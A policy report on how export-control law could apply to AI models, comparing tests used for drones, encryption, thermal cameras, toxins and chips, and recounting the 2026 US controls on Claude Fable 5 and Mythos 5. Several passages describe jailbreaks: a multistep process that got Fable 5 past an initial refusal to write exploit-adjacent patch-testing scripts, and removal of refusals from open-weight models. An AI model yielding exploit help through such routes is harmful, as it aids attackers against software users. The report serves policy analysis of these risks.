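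A model's answer could count as an export even if access to the model does not. US rules control technical information about weapons whether a person or a machine wrote it. In tests described in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the Law Reform Institute and an expert on arms exports found that public AI models could produce information likely to fall under those controls. If an answer can be an export, the provider would need to consider the content of individual answers. Its classifiers already check answers for danger, but not for export classification.

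If the law did treat access as an export, the provider of product A would know more than an ordinary exporter about how its product is used. A company that ships a fermenter rarely sees it again, but the provider sees each request and can stop serving a customer whose questions turn from brewing to anthrax. The provider knows much less about who is asking, because a name and a payment card don't establish a person's nationality or employer, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users can't investigate them all. Rules based on conduct therefore suit product A better than rules based on nationality.

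Product B splits the relevant knowledge between two companies. The model's provider can investigate the app's maker as an exporter would any business customer, and a recipe company with no recipes would be a red flag. But the maker may know the users' email addresses, while the provider sees only their questions, all from one account. Neither company can easily connect a suspicious request with a person. If the law made both responsible for knowing the end user, both might fail to identify that person. A more practical rule would require the maker to pass on an anonymous identifier for each user and the provider to act on what it sees.

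Buyers of product C receive the weights, so a sale abroad looks much more like an ordinary export. But the seller knows almost nothing about the buyer, who may be one of a million people on an app store. The seller also cannot rely on the size of an order to spot a suspicious buyer, because an attacker needs only one copy of a model and can duplicate it for free. A nuclear programme, by contrast, needs thousands of centrifuge parts, and a large order may attract attention.

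A catch-all would still cover some sales of product C. If a foreign military laboratory asked for the unencrypted weights but had no interest in the recipes, the maker would have good reason to refuse. This benefit is narrow, but it places no burden on other customers. A catch-all can't be expected to screen ordinary app-store sales, because the seller sees no red flags.

### Published software is mostly outside the rules

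The laboratory in that example could probably avoid the maker by downloading the base model. US export rules generally do not apply to published software or technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. Catch-all controls don't change this, because they cover unlisted items only if those items are subject to the regulations, and published software is not.

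Whether an open-weight model counts as published depends partly on its licence. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) made this point about the short-lived control on model weights, which excluded published models. A licence that lets anyone copy and share the weights fits the definition of "published" well, but one that forbids users to pass them on may not.

The exclusion has an odd effect on product C. Suppose an American company downloads a published model, fine-tunes it on recipes and sells the app under a licence that forbids copying. The catch-all rules apply to its modified weights because they are not published. The original model may be just as capable and have the same hidden knowledge, but it remains outside the rules and free to download. The controls therefore place a duty on the company without making the dangerous capability harder to get.

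The United States could change this, as it has for other published files. Some published encryption software remains subject to the regulations until its publisher notifies the government. Certain computer files that let a machine make a gun also remain subject to the regulations, even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for the most dangerous model weights would bring them under the rules, but only American developers and people who handle the files under US jurisdiction would have much reason to comply.

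It would also end open release for those models, because a developer can't check customers while letting strangers download the weights. Another article in Just Security objects that customer checks would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Constitutional law is a further obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the US guarantee of free speech probably doesn't protect model weights themselves. But they classify a government restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it takes place, and American courts are usually suspicious of such limits.

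### Where controls might still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are stages that many users depend on and few companies control. This seems right, but such stages are hard to find for AI.

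Chips and large data centres are the clearest candidates for end-use controls. Few companies make the most advanced chips, a data centre is hard to hide, and the sellers have contracts with their customers. Large business accounts for hosted models share some of these advantages. In both cases, the supplier knows who the buyer is and can refuse to supply it, which is not true of an app store or a website with downloadable weights.

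R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can function only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials track physical goods through serial numbers and similar means. This goes too far, since the provider of a hosted model can cut off a customer within minutes, faster than any customs officer could recover a machine. The argument is much stronger against controls on copies of software, which have no serial numbers and leave nothing to inspect.

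Even export controls on physical goods such as chips can lose their effect. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It expects people to get around any single point of control and recommends several layers, including limits on computing power and controls on access to models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further, calling the chip controls a cautionary tale. It notes that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

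That usage figure doesn't show that the models are equally capable, because customers may choose a model that is cheap and good enough. In 2026 tests of hacking ability, open-weight models were still several months behind the best closed ones. Chip controls may account for some of that delay, and they may also have encouraged Chinese companies to find more efficient methods, but the usage figures can't distinguish between these effects.

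The history of encryption is a more serious warning. Until the late 1990s, US export rules classed strong encryption software as a weapon. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned the pages into computers overseas.

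The restrictions also made ordinary products less secure. American companies sold foreign customers versions of their software with weaker encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days. The government greatly relaxed the rules in 2000. By then foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, so the controls mainly hurt American companies and their lawful customers.

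AI models are harder to reproduce than encryption software. One good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but a leading base model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and requires scarce chips. A government can therefore hope to delay a rival model, though it could never delay the spread of a mathematical method. Once a developer anywhere has published the weights, that advantage disappears and the situation closely resembles that of PGP. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Z.ai can't have built the model in response, but anyone who lost access to the American product could download the Chinese one.

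## How do export rules treat ordinary goods with a controlled capability inside?

Export law has no single rule for a harmless product with something dangerous inside. A mapping drone can fall into the same category as a cruise missile because of how far it could fly, even if its owner never flies it that far. Botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, is exempt from most export controls once a company has packaged it as an approved medicine. The outcome depends on which test officials chose for each kind of product, and four tests recur: the most the product could theoretically do, the effort needed to unlock a disabled function, whether someone could recover the dangerous part, and the product's intended market. A cooking app built on a powerful AI model could need a licence under one of these tests and be exempt under another.

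### Missiles and drones: the theoretical maximum

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of governments that agree on common export rules for missiles, drones and their parts. Its *Guidelines for Transfer* set out two aims: to limit the spread of systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to avoid impeding national space programmes. These aims conflict because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead.

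The members therefore classify a vehicle by what it could do. Under MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the most sensitive class, Category I, includes every complete rocket or drone that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The class covers space launchers and reconnaissance drones as well as missiles. Range means the maximum distance the design allows with full fuel tanks. For a drone, this is the one-way distance on the most fuel-efficient flight. Plans for a return flight, operating restrictions and the reach of the data link don't reduce it.

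A hypothetical company sells a mapping drone that carries 300 kg of cameras, and advertises a working distance of 150 km because its radio link reaches no further. The drone could fly 700 km one way with full tanks, so its range under the rules is 700 km. The cameras weigh less than 500 kg, but governments also consider whether a buyer could trade range for payload. If the drone could carry 500 kg for 350 km by taking less fuel, it belongs in Category I.

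Whether the Annex covers an ordinary component can depend on the phrase "capable of", which is broader than "specially designed" or "designed or modified". A component is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other use. A titanium-coated pump designed for a missile is "designed or modified" for one, even though it can also handle other corrosive liquids. Any military-grade memory circuit is "capable of" working in a guidance system, even if nobody has configured it for one.

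Under the same approach, a system that includes a Category I item also becomes Category I, unless the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". Without this rule, an exporter could avoid the controls by building the item into a harmless product.

Laboratory equipment can face a similar test. BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) added automated peptide synthesizers, machines that join amino acids into chains, to the US control list. The Australia Group, whose members are 42 countries and the European Union, coordinates controls on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons. Newer synthesizers can make chains of more than 100 amino acids, and most of the controlled protein toxins are longer than that. The control applies to a machine that can make at least one millimole (a measure of the number of molecules) of peptide with its largest compatible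 reaction vessels, so a seller can't avoid it by supplying smaller ones.

### Encryption: the effort to unlock

Manufacturers sometimes ship a network device with strong encryption built in but switched off, and sell the function later as an upgrade. According to BIS's official guidance, *Cryptographic Activation*, the main encryption entry on the US control list covers devices whose encryption the buyer can use, but not devices that still need a "cryptographic activation", such as a licence key, before the encryption will work. Once someone activates the encryption, the device falls under the controls.

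The lock qualifies only if the manufacturer built it and tied each activation to a single device or to one customer's devices, so a lock that opened on every device with the same code would not qualify. A key based on the serial number can qualify, as can a digitally signed certificate. If the lock isn't secure, the controls apply from the start, even while the encryption is off.

The exemption probably exists because the buyer of a properly locked device can't use its encryption until the manufacturer issues a key. The manufacturer can check the export rules at that point. BIS gives examples of suitable locking mechanisms but sets no minimum cost or time that an attacker would need to defeat one.

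The exemption has been stable. BIS moved it from a separate note into the main definition without changing its scope, after a 2016 revision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group that coordinates controls on dual-use goods. BIS applies a looser version of the test to some internet-connected devices for civilian industry. Among other conditions, it exempts them if they use only published or commercial encryption standards and the user "cannot easily" change how the encryption works. A device can therefore qualify even if an expert could change its encryption with some effort.

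### Thermal cameras: low limits and self-disabling parts

A thermal camera, which forms a picture from heat, can help an electrician find an overheating cable or a soldier find people at night. BIS's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) reprints the main US export-control entry for cameras, which has several exemptions that cover many civilian models.

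A camera with one common class of heat sensor is exempt if it has a maximum rate of nine frames a second or less. That is fast enough for inspecting a building but too slow to follow a fast target well, which is presumably why officials chose it. Another exemption requires each pixel to cover an angle of at least two thousandths of a radian, or about two metres at a distance of one kilometre, so a person that far away would fill less than one pixel. The lens must also be fixed, and the camera must either have no way to view the image or be designed for a single kind of job and to prevent modification by the user.

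Cameras for cars have a different exemption, because drivers need a fast, clear picture to see pedestrians at night. The exemption allows the full capability but makes it difficult to use outside the car. The camera must serve only to help the driver, in a civilian passenger vehicle weighing less than 4,500 kg. It must work only in that vehicle or at an authorised test facility, and it must contain an active mechanism that disables it when someone removes it from the vehicle.

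Some exemptions for another class of sensor require more. One exempts a camera with a part that limits its sensitivity if the camera stops working when that part is removed. Another exempts a camera that can't output a viewable image if its sensor becomes permanently inoperable when removed. BIS can ask the manufacturer for details to check these claims.

The exemption for slow cameras has no such condition about tampering. If a camera's hardware could produce 30 frames a second and only its software holds it to nine, it is open to argument whether the software limit counts in determining the "maximum frame rate." AI developers would face the same argument over whether a trained refusal counts as a limit on what a model can do.

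An exporter that knows an exempt slow thermal camera is for a military user still needs a licence for most countries, much as it would under a catch-all control. In 2024 BIS dropped this requirement for a group of close allies. Over the previous decade it had approved thousands of applications to export thermal cameras and related parts to those countries and refused none. The cameras had also become ordinary products. Many buildings used them to check visitors for fever during the COVID-19 pandemic, and manufacturers in China and elsewhere sold them freely. This wide availability led officials to relax the rule for allies but not for every country.

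### Medicines and vaccines: intended market and recovery

Botulinum toxin, the active ingredient in Botox and similar medicines, is on the Australia Group's list of agents that could serve as weapons. The US list therefore has separate entries for the toxin and the medicine.

Under BIS's 2024 rule, a preparation counts as a medical product only if it is a pharmaceutical formulation for treating people or animals, the seller has packaged it for distribution as a clinical or medical product, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it for sale or for use as an investigational drug. Medical products containing botulinum toxin need a licence only for countries that the United States restricts on anti-terrorism grounds. Those containing most other listed toxins face somewhat stricter controls. The same toxins shipped in bulk, or for any other use, fall under the strict entry.

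The definition sets no maximum quantity. Officials rely on the product's form and another agency's approval, both of which a customs officer can easily check. The test probably works because each package of medicine contains so little toxin that anyone who wanted a dangerous amount would have to buy and process a great many packages.

Classifying a product by its contents alone can obstruct useful work. BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2021) describes a COVID-19 vaccine made from vesicular stomatitis virus, a controlled virus that developers often use to carry vaccine genes. Until January 2021, this vaccine needed a licence for every country, because BIS exempted only vaccines that worked *against* a listed agent and the coronavirus was not listed. That requirement did not apply to an Ebola vaccine containing genes from the same virus, because Ebola is listed. BIS then extended the exemption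 to vaccines that contain a listed agent, so the coronavirus vaccine needed a licence for only a few countries.

A killed virus can't infect anyone, but a sample of it may still contain fragments of genetic material that a laboratory could copy. The US entry for genetic elements covers such a sample if the fragments are "recoverable", which BIS defines by how and why someone prepared the sample. The fragments count as recoverable if the preparation is intended or known to make them easier to isolate, copy or identify, so officials don't have to estimate what someone could extract with enough effort. A killed virus prepared as a reference sample for genetic testing would probably meet the definition, while one that a hospital had simply sterilised as waste probably would not.

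### Chips: checking what the seller reports

All of these tests depend on knowing what a product can do, and the seller usually knows more than the government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) addresses this with outside testing. It allows case-by-case review of applications to sell certain advanced chips to China, which officials previously refused by default. The chips must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits.

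The exporter must report the chip's specifications and explain any change since its launch. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must confirm the specifications, and it may test only a sample from the batch. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was published. This condition seems to stop companies from designing a new, weaker chip just for China, as Nvidia did with the H20 under earlier limits.

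A chip that passes the laboratory test, which establishes what it can do, still needs a licence. Other conditions deal with who will benefit from the chip. The buyer must screen remote users, for example, because a Chinese data centre could rent the chips to someone whom the exporter could not lawfully supply.

### How an AI model differs from a locked device

Officials wrote these rules for physical goods and encryption products, so applying their tests to AI models is analysis, not a statement of current law. The comparison is useful mainly for showing where those tests don't fit AI models.

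The greatest difference is that an unlocked model can be copied. Someone who wants to use 10,000 car cameras outside their cars has to defeat the mechanism in each one. If that takes $50 of work per camera, the total is $500,000. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model does so once and can post the result online. If the training run costs $500 and 10,000 people download the model, the cost is five cents each. These figures are invented, but the cost per user of unlocking a model falls towards zero as more people copy it, while the cost per camera stays about the same.

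Physical products can have this weakness too. If a camera's frame limit is only a software setting, one person can publish modified software for every owner to install. The encryption rule addresses this by requiring a separate activation for each device or customer. A trained refusal in an open-weight model isn't tied to a particular copy or customer, so a method that removes it from one copy works on all of them. Under the encryption standard, the model's dangerous abilities would count as already unlocked when the developer publishes the weights.

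No one has demonstrated a reliable equivalent of the self-disabling sensor for an AI model either. Researchers have tried to train models that become useless when someone tampers with them, but TamperBench found a successful attack on every model it tested. A company could instead encrypt a closed model's weights inside a secure chip, so that they run only on that device. This would be closer to the car camera, but it would achieve little for a cooking app based on a model that anyone can download.

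A manufacturer usually can't repair a camera's lock after selling it, but the provider of a hosted model can retrain a classifier within hours and protect all its customers at once. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a weaker lock on a hosted model than on a device, provided someone watches for failures and fixes them. Approval at the time of sale would not be enough, because the provider can also weaken a safeguard later, deliberately or by accident.

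A model's theoretical maximum is also harder to establish. Engineers can calculate a drone's range from its fuel, weight and aerodynamics, but nobody can calculate a model's hacking skill from its weights. A new training method may also raise that skill without any change to the base model, as happened between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A test of the maximum therefore needs a stated limit on the effort involved. The rules for scientific high-speed cameras provide a precedent. BIS classifies a modular camera by its maximum capability with the plug-ins available according to the manufacturer's specifications, which excludes parts that might be invented later. The limit for an AI model would have to be wider, since outsiders make many of the tools that people connect to models.

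The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) lets an exporter send software that fixes defects in a lawfully exported product without a new approval, if the software doesn't otherwise improve the product's performance. A repaired classifier would fit that exception well. A new training run that made the model better at writing code might not, because it could also make the model better at hacking.

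### The four tests applied to three AI products

The tests separate products A, B and C differently. In the table, all three are assumed to use a base model with a dangerous capability.

| Test | Closest existing rule | A: hosted assistant | B: app on a hosted model | C: app with open weights on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | Range and payload of missiles and drones | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
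| Effort to unlock | Switched-off encryption | Depends on how well the provider's safeguards resist jailbreaks | Depends on the same safeguards, if they cover the app | Controlled, because one modification works on every copy |
| Recoverability | Controlled items inside a larger system | Mostly exempt, because the weights stay on the server | Mostly exempt, for the same reason | Controlled, because the user can copy the weights |
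| Intended market | Medicines containing toxins | Controlled, because it has no narrow purpose | Exempt | Exempt, unless the rule treats the weights as a bulk shipment |

The theoretical maximum test is the strictest and distinguishes least between products. It would put a recipe app in the same class as an unrestricted hacking assistant if both used the same model. Such a broad test may be acceptable for large drones, which have few makers and buyers, but it would be much harder to defend for apps, because thousands of small companies build on the same handful of base models.

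The intended-market test has the opposite weakness. Packaging protects the public from a toxin because each package holds only a little of it, but a single copy of product C holds the entire model. A tutoring app with open weights on the device is closer to a bulk shipment of the toxin in a box labeled for one patient. The test suits product B better, because its users receive only one answer at a time and its provider can notice someone trying to collect a dangerous set of answers.

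Recoverability is the best test for telling B from C, which look identical to a customer. It also has a close precedent in the missile regime's exception for items that nobody can separate, remove or duplicate. But it misses jailbreaks, because a user who gets dangerous answers from product A has taken no weights, just as someone who misuses a car camera while it is still in the car has removed no part. A test based on the effort needed to unlock the capability covers jailbreaks, but only if testers can measure that effort and measure it again whenever the safeguards change.

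The thermal camera rules suggest a further adjustment for product C. Officials relaxed a control on sales to some countries, partly because foreign companies were selling equivalent cameras, but kept it for other destinations. The same reasoning would exempt a recipe app whose model anyone can already download. But availability alone is a weaker argument for exempting AI models than it was for cameras, because officials also had years of licence records in which camera sales to those countries had caused no problem. No comparable record exists for AI models.

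## What happened when the United States applied export controls to Claude Fable 5?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The two products shared one underlying model. Officials believed a jailbreak of the public product had exposed the hacking skill of the restricted one. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same things. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) states that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

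### From release to restoration

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners with fewer. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test advanced models before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. But several people told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

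Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, Tech Policy Press reports. Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company, who said that the officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had never mentioned a national security threat before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow.

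The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the letter to require an individual licence for any export or transfer of the two models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement included deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco.

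The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By midnight it had disabled both models worldwide, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed online.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

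| Period | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | A small group of trusted partners | The public |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | More than 100 US institutions, with their foreign employees | No customers |
| From July 1 | A set of US organisations, while Anthropic sought approval for more partners | The public |

Mythos, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. This order suggests that Commerce was looking at the customers rather than at how much dangerous help each product would give. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would end up with someone else. They could judge that risk for about 100 named institutions, but not for the hundreds of millions of people to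 whom Anthropic had offered Fable 5.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, as summarised by Rozenshtein, the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and applied export controls only after the company refused.

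Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence from the government of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company added that its own staff, outside organisations and the US and UK governments had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

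The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A senior official accused it of "recklessness" and said its staff had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat, said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Part of this dispute may come from treating a repair and a withdrawal as the same request, since a company can refuse to withdraw a product while still offering to repair it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

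Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once advised on the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls, read a copy of the research that Anthropic supplied. According to her description in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model batches of open-source code with known vulnerabilities and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers used a manual, multistep process to get it to write automated scripts for testing whether a patch worked.

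Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. But a script that tests a patch often works by triggering the flaw, so it can also give an attacker a starting point. This may explain why the two sides disagreed about whether the work was routine maintenance or a weapon.

### What the comparison tests established

During the shutdown, Anthropic ran the tasks from the Amazon report on other models. It reports that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

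These results are good evidence that switching off Fable 5 did not keep this help from attackers. They could have used GPT-5.5, which Commerce did not restrict, or a Chinese model that a letter to Anthropic could not affect. The demonstrated harm, measured as uplift, was close to zero.

The tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. The code in the report contained known and fairly simple flaws, so these tasks could not have revealed a large difference between Fable 5 and its rivals. A better test would apply the same technique to much harder code and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and the weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published account describes only tests on the original findings.

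Officials have published less. Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter, and Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. On the public evidence, Anthropic's description of this jailbreak is more convincing, although the government may have had unreleased classified or commercial information.

Anthropic's retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also produces more false alarms. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new jailbreaks.

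According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if that is right, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that its secretary, Lutnick, had found inadequate. Anthropic's announcement includes no test results from CAISI. Lutnick's own finding, on June 26, was more limited. He called the safeguards "appropriate" for letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5.

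### The terms of the settlement

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic announced that it will give selected government partners early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with testing. It will notify officials about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research and help write a voluntary industry standard. It is also drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

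Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. Its clients had an interest in that criticism, but it is valid, because a developer could not tell from the letter which jailbreak would lead to another shutdown.

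The letter's influence extended beyond Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners after the government asked it to limit the launch. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Officials could present the limited release as the voluntary cooperation the executive order had called for, but two weeks earlier they had shown what could happen to a company that refused.

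### The legal grounds for the letter

The June 12 letter was an is-informed letter, and Lutnick cited two legal powers as Commerce's authority to send it.

One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier AI model fits that phrase reasonably well, but another part of section 4817 requires interagency review and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed those steps and, if not, what allowed it to skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The head of BIS maintained that the letter needed no interagency review.

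The other power was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities of the two models give this concern a factual basis. But Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign person, regardless of country or use. The firm calls this unprecedented.

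The best argument for a worldwide control is that one limited to listed countries would be easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in a third country or disguise a computer's location. But a worldwide control can be evaded too. R Street notes that nothing in the order stopped an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner.

A narrower concern would have suited section 744.22 better. Semafor reports that US officials worried about Anthropic's release of Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Commerce could have required a licence for those partners alone. However, Fortune reports that an Anthropic spokesperson denied that officials had raised Chinese access with the company. A worry about one Mythos partner would also not explain a ban on Fable 5.

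### Is using a model an export?

Even if both powers were available, Commerce could require a licence only for the export or transfer of a controlled item. Rozenshtein considers whether that item could be the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, or any access to the running model.

The weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. Customers never receive them, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that worried the government.

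Lutnick's letter instead covered the models as a whole and treated remote use as a transfer. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as stretching laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover mere use. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown observes that the letter doesn't identify any item for which Fable 5 is required. The definition mentions "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before this kind of AI model existed.

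BIS's past guidance is a further obstacle because it generally treats remote use of software as outside the export rules. Companies have relied for years on BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the agency's website.

For foreign users inside the United States, Commerce also had to show a "release" of technology or source code, which a deemed export requires. Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce could show one. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because potential access doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, the network's design or the source code.

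Commerce could answer that enough replies do reveal the model, since competitors can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has often complained about. The essay in Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs, yet the rule on deemed exports doesn't cover object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, distillation probably doesn't make a chat session one either. Distillation was also a different danger from the jailbreak that prompted the letter.

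The theory that a model's answers can be controlled technology avoids some of these problems, because Anthropic clearly releases each answer to the person who asked. But Lutnick named two models in the letter and did not describe any category of answers or any controlled item they would help someone build. Most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with hacking. To ban all of it on this theory, Commerce would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to block the controlled answers, so the legal question again depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

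Other legal routes were no easier. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, as in the measures against Russia, but the main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A list-based control would have been clearer, but the administration had already dropped the Biden-era entry for model weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the control list's temporary 0Y521 category to publish the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know in advance whether a model was likely to be controlled, but officials would first have to decide how to measure the model's abilities.

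Together, the objections make the broad reading of the letter doubtful but do not prove it unlawful. Rozenshtein calls the authority "plausible", and export law gives officials wide discretion over national security. Commerce's position was strongest for foreign employees who had access to the weights and weakest for ordinary customers who could only query the model.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

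Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, took these questions to court. It makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Those developers would have lost access even if Anthropic had managed to keep its American users online.

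Legion sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, D.C., and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to cancel the order and suspend it in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act (which governs how agencies make decisions) and the main sanctions statute. It also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials that the government may not restrict.

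The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers as saying the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so Commerce can still send a similar letter based on the same reading of the law. An 18-day control is hard to challenge because the government can withdraw it before a court rules.

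Anthropic had its own reasons to settle. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have worried that the government could turn off its models at any time.

### Congress and the missing power

Before the Fable 5 letter, Congress had begun work on the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act allows BIS to regulate. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The sponsors of the Senate version state that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access, in Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

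Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power Lutnick assumed in June. That inference is reasonable, but a court might give it limited weight because legislators sometimes write a bill to clarify a power an agency already has.

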